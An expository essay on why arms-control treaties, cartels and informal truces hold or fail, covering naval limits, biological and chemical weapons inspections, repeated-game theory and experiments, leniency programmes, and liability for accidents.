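Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, had accepted the lower ratio because the treaty also obliged the Americans to shrink their fleet, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. The United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. But many Japanese officers wanted 70% of American strength instead of 60%. An American fleet would have to cross the Pacific under attack from submarines. If it set out with ten battleships and lost three on the way, a Japanese fleet of seven would match it,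 but a fleet of six would still be outnumbered.

These officers gained influence after the London treaty, which they regarded as a humiliation, and after the army seized Manchuria in 1931. In 1934 Japan demanded equality with the United States and Britain. When they refused, it gave the two years' notice that the treaty required, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Britain, France and the United States tried to keep some limits with a new treaty in 1936. It would cut the maximum gun size to 14 inches, but only if the other Washington powers agreed, as the text at the National Library of New Zealand shows. Japan did not agree, and in 1937 it began building the Yamato, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns.

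The bargain failed because Japan no longer wanted to keep it, not because detection failed. Japan left openly, and its rivals had years to respond. Its leaders had come to prefer an unrestricted race to restraint at 60%, which made the game a deadlock. They misjudged the race, since American shipyards could build far more than Japanese ones, but inspectors could not have corrected that mistake.

### The Biological Weapons Convention and Biopreparat

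A biological weapons plant is much harder to recognise than a battleship. The tanks that grow anthrax for a weapon can also grow bacteria for a vaccine, and a government has good reason to study dangerous germs even if it only wants to protect its soldiers from them.

Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons in 1968, and President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969. According to Pandora Report's *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention* (2025), non-aligned states pressed for strict verification, but Cold War tensions led negotiators to postpone the question. The Soviet Union would sign only a treaty without verification. The United States and Britain agreed, partly because they thought that biological weapons had little military value and that inspectors could not reliably find them. A member that suspects a violation can consult the others or complain to the UN Security Council,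 where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme, much of it under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The Atlantic Council puts Biopreparat's staff at around 60,000 and the programme's annual output at tons of anthrax, smallpox and other agents. Other estimates place about half of those people at Biopreparat and the rest at military and agricultural institutes. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Some American scientists found this plausible, and outsiders could not investigate in the city until 1992.

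Members tried to repair the treaty without amending it. According to Meselson, Kaplan and Mokulsky, they added to its "very limited" provisions through agreements at review conferences. These additions included annual declarations about high-security laboratories, but a government could leave out anything it wanted to hide.

The West learned the scale of the programme from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's four major research institutes, defected in October 1989, according to a presentation from CISSM (2019), a security studies centre at the University of Maryland. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, followed in 1992. The National Defense University points out that Biopreparat's managers lacked clearance to know about high-level decisions, so their testimony is better evidence of what the programme made than of why Soviet leaders wanted it.

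The lack of inspections also hurt the side that kept its word. Alibek later wrote that he had believed the United States was running a similar programme until December 1991, when he toured American sites with a Soviet delegation and found none. Soviet leaders might have continued their programme anyway. But if some of them would have stopped had they believed the United States had stopped, as in a stag hunt, the United States had no way to show them that it had.

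### The protocol that failed in 2001

From 1995, negotiators in Geneva worked on a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have required members to declare their main biological facilities and accept visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the protocol would not make cheating easier to detect and would put defence secrets and companies' confidential information at risk. This was the transparency-security trade-off, applied to drug companies' secrets as well as military ones.

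The companies could draw on some experience. In 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia had agreed to visit one another's biological sites, and in 1994 Russian inspectors visited plants owned by the drug company Pfizer. An opinion piece in UnHerd (2022) says later American resistance stemmed from that episode. It also says the 1992 process uncovered Biopreparat, although Pasechnik had told the British about it three years earlier.

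The risk of false alarms supported the American objection. Suppose 1,000 plants are open to visits and one of them makes weapons. If visitors have an 80% chance of recognising that plant and wrongly suspect 5% of the others, they will raise about 50 false alarms. Even if they recognise the weapons plant, fewer than one alarm in 50 will be correct.

The European Union and other supporters of the draft accepted that it would miss some violators. They thought declarations and visits would still make cheating harder, since a government would have to keep weapons work out of its best facilities or invent a cover story good enough to withstand expert questioning. A false declaration would also be a violation, and easier to prove than a plan to make weapons. They could add that negotiators had already weakened the draft to satisfy the United States and its drug industry.

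Biopreparat offers some evidence for their view. When American and British experts visited four of its sites in January 1991, their hosts denied everything, but the visitors saw enough to conclude that the work was for weapons. However, they had Pasechnik's information about where to go and what to ask, which ordinary visitors under the protocol would have lacked. The talks collapsed after the United States rejected the protocol, and the treaty still has no inspectors.

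### How the Chemical Weapons Convention works

The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members. They must declare any chemical weapons and the plants that made them, and destroy both while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch. Eight states declared a total of 72,304 tonnes, according to OPCW (2025), and all of it had been destroyed by July 2023.

Members must also declare civilian plants that work with dangerous chemicals, and the treaty sorts these chemicals by how useful they are for weapons. Schedule 1 covers nerve agents such as sarin and other substances with almost no civilian use. Schedule 2 covers weapons ingredients that industry uses in small amounts. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which was a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. A fourth group covers other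 plants that make organic chemicals and could switch to making weapons. In 2024 inspectors made 200 visits to industry: 11 to Schedule 1 sites, 42 to Schedule 2, 10 to Schedule 3 and 137 to the fourth group. The fourth group has more than 4,000 plants, so at that rate each would be visited about once in 30 years. These visits make it risky for a government to use a declared plant for weapons over a long period, but inspectors would probably miss a short production run.

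Under the treaty, any member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection of any site in that state's territory, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote against it within 12 hours. To protect unrelated secrets, the accused state may cover equipment, shut down computers and negotiate which rooms the inspectors enter.

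No state had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Members have preferred improvised missions with narrower mandates, including several to Syria. OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) records that France and other states formally requested clarification in March 2026, a milder step under the same treaty article.

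States probably avoid requesting challenge inspections because a request can reveal what their intelligence services know, and a search that finds nothing helps the accused. An inspection power deters violations only if states are likely to use it. If challenge inspections would expose 90% of violations, but states request them in only 5% of cases, they catch 4.5% of violations.

In his *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (OPCW, 2026), the head of the OPCW called allegations of chemical attacks in Sudan's civil war a serious concern, but said that his staff had no authority to act on their own initiative and that no one had sent a sufficiently substantiated request. Diplomatic pressure on Sudan continued in November, when Matiashe (2026), in *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan Over Chemical Weapons*, reported that African states had left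 the country out of their latest line-up for the Executive Council.

### Syria

Syria joined the convention in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack killed about 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries removed and destroyed. Inspectors confirmed the destruction of all 27 production plants it had declared.

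But they never accepted the declaration as complete. A sarin attack hit the town of Ltamenah in 2017, three years after the declared stockpile was gone, and the OPCW later blamed Bashar al-Assad's government. Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) reasons that Syria had either hidden some of its sarin or started making it again. The United States bombed Syrian targets after chemical attacks in 2017 and 2018. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that Washington and its allies should have demanded a challenge inspection in 2018 instead. In 2021 the convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights. Neither the bombing nor the suspension persuaded Assad to correct the declaration.

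Inspectors made real progress only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new government let them visit suspected sites, and in May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several of these sites, according to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council in June that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. The United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons* records that Russia's delegate disputed the findings. The Syrian government, which had helped with the search, endorsed them.

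The search is still difficult with a cooperative host. Syria had declared 26 sites, and the OPCW suspects over 100 more. In January 2026 inspectors went to a base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders and learned that they had been moved a month earlier, reportedly to a scrapyard. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW told Flatoff that he did not believe a fully accurate declaration would ever be possible (*New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, 2026). The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026), and by September Syria had destroyed 42 of the bombs (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026).

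The convention still led to the removal of 1,300 tonnes of chemicals from Syria under Assad, during a war. Inspectors also knew for years that the government's declaration was false or incomplete. But they could not find the hidden weapons without the government's help, and the states that believed them could not agree on a response, partly because Russia protected Assad in the Security Council.

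### What separates the cases

| | Battleships | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Can outsiders see it?** | Yes, years before completion | Rarely | Large plants and stockpiles sometimes, small stores rarely |
| **Does it resemble civilian work?** | No | Yes, vaccine and drug production | Partly; nerve agents have almost no civilian use |
| **How fast can a cheat gain?** | In three years or more | In weeks, once a plant is ready | In days, from a hidden stock |
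| **Can others answer?** | Yes, by building ships | Strong states can, with other weapons | Outside powers can, if they choose to |

Inspection is unnecessary when outsiders can see the item, cannot mistake it for something else and have years to react. Inspectors can help if any of these conditions is missing. But finding a violation achieves little when the violator expects no effective response, as in Syria.

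Three cases cannot show how much each variable matters, because battleships had the advantage on almost all of them, but the exceptions are more informative. The excess weight of Japan's cruisers was hard to detect, but the treaty survived because Japan gained so little from it. The Biological Weapons Convention survived a far larger violation, probably because the United States had nuclear weapons and would not have been defenceless against a Soviet biological attack. In the payoff matrix, S was low enough to anger the United States but not low enough to make it build biological weapons again.

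## Repeated dealings among armies, cartels and navies

In quiet sectors of the Western Front, British and German soldiers often went for weeks making little effort to kill each other. They had no formal agreement, and their generals disapproved, but each side could see what the other did and knew it would face an enemy in the same trench the next day. Rival railways, navies and, more recently, AI developers also deal with each other repeatedly, so each has something to lose by cheating.

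### How much the future has to matter

Whether that loss deters cheating depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the next round counts relative to this one. It includes the chance that there is a next round. If a government values next year's benefits at 95% of this year's and thinks there is a 90% chance the agreement will still matter then, its δ is about 0.86.

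Suppose A and B have both shown restraint so far, and each will race forever if the other cheats once. Restraint brings A a payoff of R in every round. Counting each later round for less than the one before, the total is R / (1 − δ). Cheating brings T once and P in every round after that, for a total of T + δP / (1 − δ). Restraint is worth at least as much as cheating when

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

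With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threshold discount factor is 2 divided by 4, or one half. At 0.9, restraint is worth 30 and cheating 14. At 0.4, restraint is worth 5 and cheating about 5.7, so A cheats.

The same fraction was the lowest chance of detection that deters cheating in a single dealing. In both calculations, a cheat weighs T against P. An inspector makes P likely, and a watchful rival makes it certain but delayed.

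Slow detection weakens the threat of punishment. If cheating goes unseen for two rounds, A collects T twice before the punishment starts, and the condition becomes δ² ≥ 1/2, so δ must be at least 0.71. If it goes unseen for four rounds, δ must be at least 0.84. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derives a continuous-time version of this condition. In the notation used here, the yearly discount rate multiplied by the years before detection must not exceed the natural logarithm of (T − P) / (T − R), which is 0.69 in the running example. A government that discounts the future by 10% a year would keep an agreement even if its rival needed almost seven years to notice a violation. One that discounts by 50% a year, perhaps because it expects to lose power, would cheat if detection took more than 17 months.

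Seven years sounds generous because the formula assumes the victim can still retaliate afterwards. Fearon points out that this may not hold in a civil war. A faction that breaks a power-sharing deal and seizes the state can destroy its opponents, leaving nobody to punish it.

Permanent retaliation also has practical drawbacks. The punisher loses 2 points in every round, so a victim will be tempted to forgive, and a rival who expects forgiveness has less to fear. A single misunderstanding also ends cooperation for good. Patient players can deter cheating with shorter punishments. At a discount factor of 0.9, two rounds of retaliation are enough, because they take 3.4 points from a cheat who gained only 2. A well-known milder strategy, tit for tat, is to start with restraint and then copy whatever the other side did last. Retaliation stops soon after the other side returns to restraint, but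 if both sides play tit for tat, one accidental shot can leave them taking turns retaliating indefinitely.

### Known endings and too many equilibria

A known last round also undermines restraint in the rounds before it. If both sides know that the tenth round is the last, each expects the other to cheat in it, because cheating then goes unpunished. Restraint in the ninth round won't change that, so both cheat then as well. The same reasoning applies to the eighth round, and so on back to the first. Two players who reason this way collect 10 points each over ten rounds, when they could have had 30 each if both had shown restraint throughout.

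Fearon thinks this problem matters little in practice because small changes to the game, such as uncertainty about which round is last, remove it. Even a treaty with a fixed expiry date seldom creates a true last round, because its members usually expect to negotiate something afterwards.

The theory has a different problem when the future is long, because it then permits almost any outcome. Under the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain any pattern of play that gives each of them, on average, more than it could secure alone. In the running example, each player can always secure 1 by racing, so steady restraint, which gives each side 3, is possible. So is an arrangement in which B lets A cheat in every third round, which gives A an average of 3.67 and B an average of 2. Permanent racing also remains an equilibrium, since a player gains nothing by being the only one to stop.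 The theory doesn't predict which of these outcomes will occur. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) note in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* that Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin, who helped build the theory, called it "somewhat disappointing" for this reason.

### Experiments with dice

Laboratory experiments can test the threshold because the experimenter sets the payoffs and the chance of another round. *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, a 2005 paper by the economist Pedro Dal Bó, describes an experiment in which 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, played prisoner's dilemmas for money, with a new partner in each game. In half of the sessions, the roll of a four-sided die after every round decided whether the game went on, with a probability of zero, one half or three quarters. In the other sessions, games lasted exactly one, two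 or four rounds, the average lengths that those probabilities produce.

Once the students had some practice, they cooperated 9% of the time when there was no second round, 27% when the chance of another round was one half, and 38% when it was three quarters. The comparison with games of fixed length shows that the open ending mattered, not only the number of rounds. In the fourth round, 35% cooperated if the die might give them a fifth, but only 11% did if they knew the fourth was the last. The students also anticipated a known ending, since 46% cooperated in the first round of the open-ended games but only 35% in the first round of the four-round games. Some still cooperated in the four-round games, whereas perfectly rational players would have defected from the start.

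Dal Bó also used two sets of payoffs, chosen to put the threshold just above 0.5 in one game and just below it in the other. In both, cheating on a cooperator earned 100 points and being cheated earned 10. Mutual cooperation earned 65 and mutual cheating 35 in the first game, compared with 75 and 45 in the second. The formula gives thresholds of 0.54 and 0.45. When the chance of another round was 0.5, both players cooperated in 3% of rounds in the first game and 19% in the second. The small change in payoffs had a large effect, as the theory predicted, but most pairs failed to cooperate even in the second game.

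Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette later pooled data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. In the first round of the seventh game, when subjects had learned how the game worked, 49% cooperated if the discount factor was high enough to sustain cooperation, and 14% did if it was too low. In their first game the gap was much smaller, 51% against 34%.

The survey also explains some of the failures above the threshold. The usual formula leaves out S, the payoff for being cheated, because it assumes that each player is sure of the other's strategy. Suppose instead that A thinks B is equally likely to cooperate until cheated or to cheat from the start. Cooperation is then A's better choice only when

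δ ≥ (T − R + P − S) / (T − S)

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, allowing for the risk of being cheated raises the threshold for the chance of another round from 0.5 to 0.6. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that 56% of experienced subjects cooperated above this stricter threshold and 16% below it. In one experiment, the loss from being cheated was eight times the gain from mutual cooperation. Hardly anyone cooperated, although the chance of another round was 0.75 and the ordinary threshold was 0.5. This supports Jervis's view that the fear of exploitation does more than anything else to drive rivals apart.

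Subjects were also 12 percentage points more likely to open by cooperating if their previous partner had done so, even though they were now playing someone else.

The players were mostly students who played for small sums, could see exactly what their partners had done and could not talk to them. The results are good evidence that a longer future makes cooperation more likely, but is often not enough to produce it. They are weak evidence of how much cooperation to expect between governments.

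### Live and let live

The sociologist Tony Ashworth studied life in the trenches through diaries, letters and memoirs. In *Trench Warfare 1914–1918* (1980), he estimated that soldiers practised some form of "live and let live" during about a third of British divisions' tours at the front. Robert Axelrod used Ashworth's research in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) as his main example of cooperation between enemies.

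Many truces began at mealtimes. Both armies brought up rations at about the same time each evening, and men who shelled the enemy's ration parties could expect to lose their own rations in return. Soldiers then extended the restraint to other hours and to bad weather. They also took care that the enemy did not mistake it for weakness. Snipers fired at one spot on a wall until they had drilled a hole through it, to show that they could hit a man if they chose, and soldiers who were attacked unexpectedly often retaliated two or three times over. Gunners shelled the same place at the same time every day, so that the enemy could take cover and the gunners' own headquarters would still hear firing.

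Battalions moved in and out of the line every week or so, which might have destroyed the arrangement by ending the dealings between particular men. But it survived because departing soldiers explained it to their replacements and the larger units on each side stayed in place for longer.

Commanders found it hard to stop the truces because they could not tell a shot meant to miss from a bad shot. The British command ordered raids, in which parties of 10 to 200 men attacked the opposing trenches, usually at night. Headquarters could check that a raid had taken place because a successful one produced prisoners and a failed one produced casualties. Raids also came without warning and killed men at close quarters, and the other side raided in return. Once soldiers on both sides expected this, holding fire during the day no longer kept them safe at night.

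Axelrod thought the soldiers were in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side would gain by weakening the enemy before the next big battle. The statistician Andrew Gelman has objected that an individual soldier gained almost nothing by shooting and risked drawing fire by showing himself. If so, T was lower than R for the men in the trenches, and they were in a stag hunt, in which retaliation was less necessary. The prisoner's dilemma would then describe the generals' view of the war better than the soldiers'. Records of swift retaliation suggest that the soldiers thought threats were necessary, but nobody can measure their payoffs closely enough to settle the question.

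### The railway cartel

Companies that fix prices also rely on repeated dealings, and they leave better records. In 1879 the railways that carried grain and other freight from Chicago to the Atlantic coast formed a cartel called the Joint Executive Committee. The cartel was legal at the time, but no court would enforce its agreements. The committee set a common price, gave each railway a share of the traffic and circulated weekly figures on how much each had carried.

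A member could cheat by secretly offering a discount to a large shipper. Its rivals would see their shares fall, but that could also happen by chance. In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), Edward Green and Robert Porter worked out how a cartel might survive such uncertainty. Whenever the market looks bad enough to suggest cheating, the members compete hard for a fixed period and then return to the agreed terms. Price wars break out in their model even though nobody ever cheats. The members may even know that the cause was probably bad luck, but they have to fight anyway, because if bad luck were an accepted excuse, each of them would cheat and blame bad luck.

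The running example shows why the wars should be short. Suppose δ is 0.9, rivals always notice real cheating, and an honest round looks like cheating one time in ten. If every suspicion starts a permanent war, the discounted average payoff from cooperation falls from 3 per round to about 2.1. If each war lasts two rounds, the average is 2.7, and cheating still earns less than cooperating. A one-round war would be too short to deter cheating.

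In *A Study of Cartel Stability*, Porter (1983) compared this theory with weekly records of the committee's prices and shipments from 1880 to 1886. He estimated that the railways charged about 66% more when they were cooperating than during price wars and carried about a third less freight, so their revenue was around 11% higher. Price wars broke out in 1881, 1884 and 1885, and each time the railways eventually restored the higher price.

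The pattern of breakdown and recovery fits the model well, but the records do not show whether each war started over a suspected discount, a real one or something else. Much of the fighting came after a new line opened in 1883, so the railways may have been fighting over how to divide the traffic as well as punishing cheats. Congress banned agreements to divide traffic in 1887.

### Rewarding the first to confess

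Modern competition authorities try to break up cartels, as the generals tried to break up truces. They change the payoffs through leniency programmes, which allow a member that reports its cartel to escape punishment. The United States introduced its programme in 1978 and strengthened it in 1993, so that a company could qualify even after an investigation had begun, but only if it was the first to come forward. The European Union followed in 1996.

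Suppose a company in a two-company cartel earns 3 per round while both collude, 5 in the round when it undercuts its partner, and 1 per round after that. Each round, the authority has a one in ten chance of discovering the cartel and fining each company 10. The expected fine is 1, which reduces the value of colluding to 2 per round. A company that undercuts its partner still risks the fine in that round, so it gets 4, and then 1 per round from then on. If the companies would resume colluding after a fine, the cartel needs a discount factor of at least 0.67 to last, up from 0.5 without fines.

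If the authority offers amnesty, a company can undercut its partner, confess and keep the full 5, which raises the threshold to 0.75. If the authority also gives the confessor its partner's fine, as some economists have proposed, the threshold rises to 0.93, and cheating is so attractive that only very patient companies will stick to the cartel.

An amnesty for one company also gives each cartel member a reason to fear the others. A company that would otherwise have stayed silent may confess because it expects a partner to confess first. This puts the companies in the position of the two suspects in the original prisoner's dilemma.

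Researchers struggle to measure leniency's effect on cartels because they see only the cartels that authorities discover. In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, Miller (2009) worked around this by using the timing of discoveries in 20 years of American cases. If leniency makes cartels easier to detect, discoveries should jump when it begins. If it also deters new cartels, discoveries should later drop below their old level because there are fewer cartels to find. Both happened after the 1993 reform. This suggests that leniency improved detection and deterrence, but other causes are possible because the evidence comes from one reform in one country.

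The European record is weaker. *Corporate Leniency Programs for Antitrust* (Hinloopen, Onderstal and Soetevent, 2023) reviews a study of 61 European cartels fined between 1990 and 2003. After the leniency programme began in 1996, fines rose and investigations were about a year and a half shorter, but the authorities did not catch more cartels. In most of the laboratory experiments the paper reviews, leniency reduced the number of cartels, though the experiments also suggest that the cartels that survive may be harder to break.

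Companies also adapt to leniency programmes. Hinloopen and colleagues describe evidence that companies in countries with effective programmes bought more minority stakes in other firms in the same country, possibly because part-owners have less to gain by betraying each other. The OECD's *The Future of Effective Leniency Programmes* (2023) reports that leniency applications fell 58% between 2015 and 2021. That could mean there are fewer cartels, or that members are less willing to confess. A likely deterrent is that European law has made it easier for a cartel's victims to sue, and amnesty from fines does not fully protect a confessor from their claims.

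### The testing moratorium

Only the threat of retaliation protected the informal moratorium on nuclear testing. The Soviet Union announced a halt in March 1958, resumed in the autumn while the United States and Britain were finishing their own tests, and stopped again in early November, after both had stopped.

The restraint lasted almost three years, but its future became less certain. President Eisenhower had first promised only a one-year pause. When an extension ran out at the end of 1959, he declared the United States free to resume testing after giving notice. France, which had promised nothing, tested its first bomb in February 1960, and the Soviet government complained that the Western alliance was benefiting from the French test. In 1961 the Berlin crisis gave Khrushchev a political reason to display Soviet strength, and his weapons programme had new designs to test.

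On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded the first bomb two days later. By early November it had carried out more than 50 tests, including the largest nuclear explosion in history, at about 50 megatons. The United States held an underground test within two weeks of the first Soviet test but did not test in the atmosphere until April 1962.

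Everyone knew about the violation at once, but the United States could not reply in kind as quickly. The Soviet Union had secretly prepared its tests while the moratorium was still in force, and the United States had not done the same. It responded partially with underground tests in the meantime. If a round is four months, the full reply took about two rounds, and with that delay the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.71.

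American officials drew this lesson when they considered the 1963 treaty banning tests in the atmosphere. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it on condition that the country keep its laboratories strong and stay ready to resume atmospheric testing promptly, and Kennedy agreed. Nobody had arranged such readiness for the moratorium. Fearon describes the treaty as self-enforcing, because each side could easily see whether the other had resumed testing and could then do the same.

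### Incidents at sea

During the 1960s, Soviet and American warships regularly followed, blocked and threatened each other. In May 1967, the American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet warships two days in a row in the Sea of Japan. A year later, a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. Both governments wanted to keep a captain's misjudgement from starting a war, but neither wanted its own ships to be the only ones to give way.

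The Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in Moscow in May 1972, regulated how their navies behaved without limiting the size of their fleets. Ships had to keep clear of each other and signal their intentions, and could not simulate attacks by pointing guns or missiles at the other side's vessels. Soviet negotiators wanted a fixed minimum distance between ships, but the Americans refused, so captains still had to use their judgement. Each navy could raise complaints through the other's naval attaché, and officers from both navies met every year to review incidents.

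Several features made retaliation a workable threat. The ships involved saw a violation immediately and could respond within minutes. Each violation was small, so neither side had to fear that a single one would be decisive. The yearly meetings also let each navy explain an incident before the other retaliated, which reduced the danger of the false alarms that troubled the railways. Because naval officers held these meetings without much publicity, they could admit a mistake with less political damage.

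The agreement survived the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, when both fleets crowded into the eastern Mediterranean, and the revival of the Cold War in the 1980s. It did not stop every clash. In February 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped the American ships Yorktown and Caron in the Black Sea, in waters the Soviet Union claimed. The two governments disagreed about the right of passage there and settled that question separately a year later.

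American naval officials credited the agreement with a marked fall in dangerous incidents. Its effect is hard to separate from that of better relations in the early 1970s, but it survived after relations worsened, which is some evidence that it helped. Cooperation was also easier here than in an arms race, because a captain who bullied a rival gained little and a collision could damage both ships. The payoff from defecting while the other side cooperated (T) was therefore never far above the payoff from mutual cooperation (R).

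### When a long future delays agreement

In all these calculations the parties already know what restraint means, but in practice they first have to agree on terms. Fearon argues that a long future can make this harder. If an agreement will last for decades, slightly better terms are worth a great deal, so each side has a reason to hold out for them.

His model has two stages. In the first, two states choose between two deals. Both would gain from either deal, but each prefers a different one, and they go without an agreement until one gives in. In the second stage, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the chosen terms. Patience makes cooperation easier to sustain in the second stage, but it delays agreement in the first because a patient state minds waiting less and values its preferred deal more.

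In the slowest equilibrium of the model, the average wait is

(x − y) / r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]

Here x and y are the values of the two deals to the state that prefers x, r is the yearly discount rate, and c₁ and c₂ are what the two states lose each year without an agreement. In Fearon's example, x is 1, y is 0 and each state loses 5 a year. If both discount the future by 10% a year, they wait one year on average and have a 63% chance of agreeing within the first year. At 2%, the average wait is five years and the chance of agreeing within the first year is 18%.

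Unequal terms are also harder to enforce. Suppose the parties in the running example agree to a deal that gives A 3.5 and B 2.5, when both could have had 3. B now has more to gain by cheating and less to lose, so it will keep the deal only if its discount factor is at least 0.63. Japan's discontent at being limited to 60% of American battleship tonnage illustrates this problem.

Fearon's main historical case is the early Cold War, when the two superpowers expected to face each other for decades and still failed to limit their arms. Some historians conclude that American officials preferred to race, which would make the situation a deadlock. Fearon thinks they disliked the cost but expected to outlast their rival. In a 1955 memorandum, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy "cannot indefinitely sustain the effort" to match American military output, and that the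 United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. After satellites made it possible to count missiles, the negotiators of the first strategic arms agreement argued mostly about which weapons to include and how many each side could keep.

Fearon himself warns that such cases may exaggerate how much bargaining matters compared with enforcement. States seldom negotiate seriously over a deal they expect someone to break, so the cases leave out most of the agreements that cheating would have ruined. He suggests studying whole areas of policy instead of only the negotiations that took place.

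The prediction about delay also depends on how the parties bargain. If only two deals are possible, parties who expect a longer future take longer to agree. If they can settle on a deal in between and know each other's interests, standard models predict immediate agreement however patient they are. If they do not know each other's interests, some models predict that patience will speed up agreement and others that it will delay it. Fearon's evidence is illustrative, as he acknowledges, because nobody has found a reliable way to measure a government's discount factor. Still, his argument can explain why two governments may go for years without an agreement that both have every reason to keep, which the threshold alone cannot explain.

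## Liability for accidents and pollution

Rivals who deal with each other repeatedly can punish each other, but other people they harm usually have no way to retaliate. In most countries, though, someone who lives beside a chemical plant can sue over a leak. Liability deters harm by making whoever could have prevented it pay for the victim's loss.

### How damages change a decision

Suppose a chemical company has a 10% chance each year of a leak that does $100 million of damage to its neighbours. A better valve would cost $3 million a year and cut the chance to 5%. The valve is worth fitting because it prevents $5 million of expected damage a year for $3 million. But a company that never pays for its leaks gains nothing by fitting it. If courts make the company pay for all the harm, its expected yearly cost is $10 million without the valve and $8 million with it ($3 million for the valve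 and $5 million in damages), so it fits the valve.

The economist Steven Shavell worked out much of the theory behind this example. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980), he compared two legal rules, assuming that courts cost nothing to run and that nobody minds risk for its own sake. Strict liability makes whoever causes harm pay for it, however careful they were, while negligence makes them pay only if they took less care than the law required. If the law requires the valve, a company that can pay in full for the harm it causes will fit it under either rule. Under negligence, it spends 3 on the valve and owes nothing for the leaks that still happen.

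Strict liability and negligence have different effects on how much dangerous activity goes on. Suppose the plant earns 6 a year before the costs of the valve and leaks. The valve costs 3 and the remaining leaks cause 5 in damage, so the plant does more harm than good. Under strict liability the company would have to cover both, so it closes the plant. Under negligence it fits the valve and keeps a profit of 3, while the neighbours bear the 5 in damage.

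### Companies that cannot pay

Liability does not fully deter companies that are unable to pay for the harm they may cause. Shavell (1986) calls such injurers judgment-proof in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. One of his examples is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of harm. The utility will treat an accident that costs billions as one that costs $100 million, because in bankruptcy it would pay no more than it owns.

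If the chemical company can pay only 40, its expected damages are 4 without the valve and 2 with it. The valve saves the company 2 but costs 3, so the company doesn't install it. The company would need assets of at least 60 for the valve to cover its cost.

| The company's position | Yearly cost without the valve | Yearly cost with the valve | Fits the valve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can pay 100, strict liability | 10 | 8 | Yes |
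| Can pay 40, strict liability | 4 | 5 | No |
| Can pay 40, negligence | 4 | 3 | Yes |
| Must insure fully, insurer can check the valve | 10 | 8 | Yes |
| Must insure fully, insurer cannot check | 10 | 13 | No |

Negligence gives the poorer company a stronger incentive than strict liability does, because installing the valve frees it from all damages instead of just making them less likely. Assets of 30 are then enough to make the valve worth installing. But the court has to know what care the company took and what care it should have taken, and it may not know either when the technology is new.

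The same problem can undo the effect of liability on a race. In the running example, damages of 3 made restraint the better choice whatever the rival did. If a racer can pay only 0.5 of the 3 it owes, T falls from 5 to 4.5 and P from 1 to 0.5, and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

Compulsory insurance is one remedy. A company with 40 in assets would not choose full cover, since three-fifths of the premium would pay for losses it would never have had to bear. If the law makes it insure, the premium reflects the whole expected harm, and the company will run the plant only if it is worth running at that price. Whether it also takes care depends on whether the insurer can check its precautions. In the last two rows of the table, the premium equals the insurer's expected payments. An insurer that can check the valve charges 5 with it and 10 without. One that can't check has to charge 10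 either way, so the company has no reason to fit the valve. Insurers can easily inspect equipment, but Shavell doubts that they can tell how well a utility trains its operators. The Soviet Union barred liability insurance, apparently for fear that it would make people careless.

The law can instead allow only companies with enough assets to operate, but this also shuts out some that would do more good than harm. Shavell imagines chemical plants that could cause losses of several million dollars but whose expected losses are only about $100,000. A company might be willing to pay $100,000 but not have the $2 million in assets that a regulator requires. He returned to both remedies in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) and found the same drawbacks.

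Courts can also make a parent company or shareholders pay, as American law once did with the shareholders of failed banks. This helps if the parent or shareholders have money and some control over what the company does. Prison may deter managers who have little money to lose, though it is expensive to impose.

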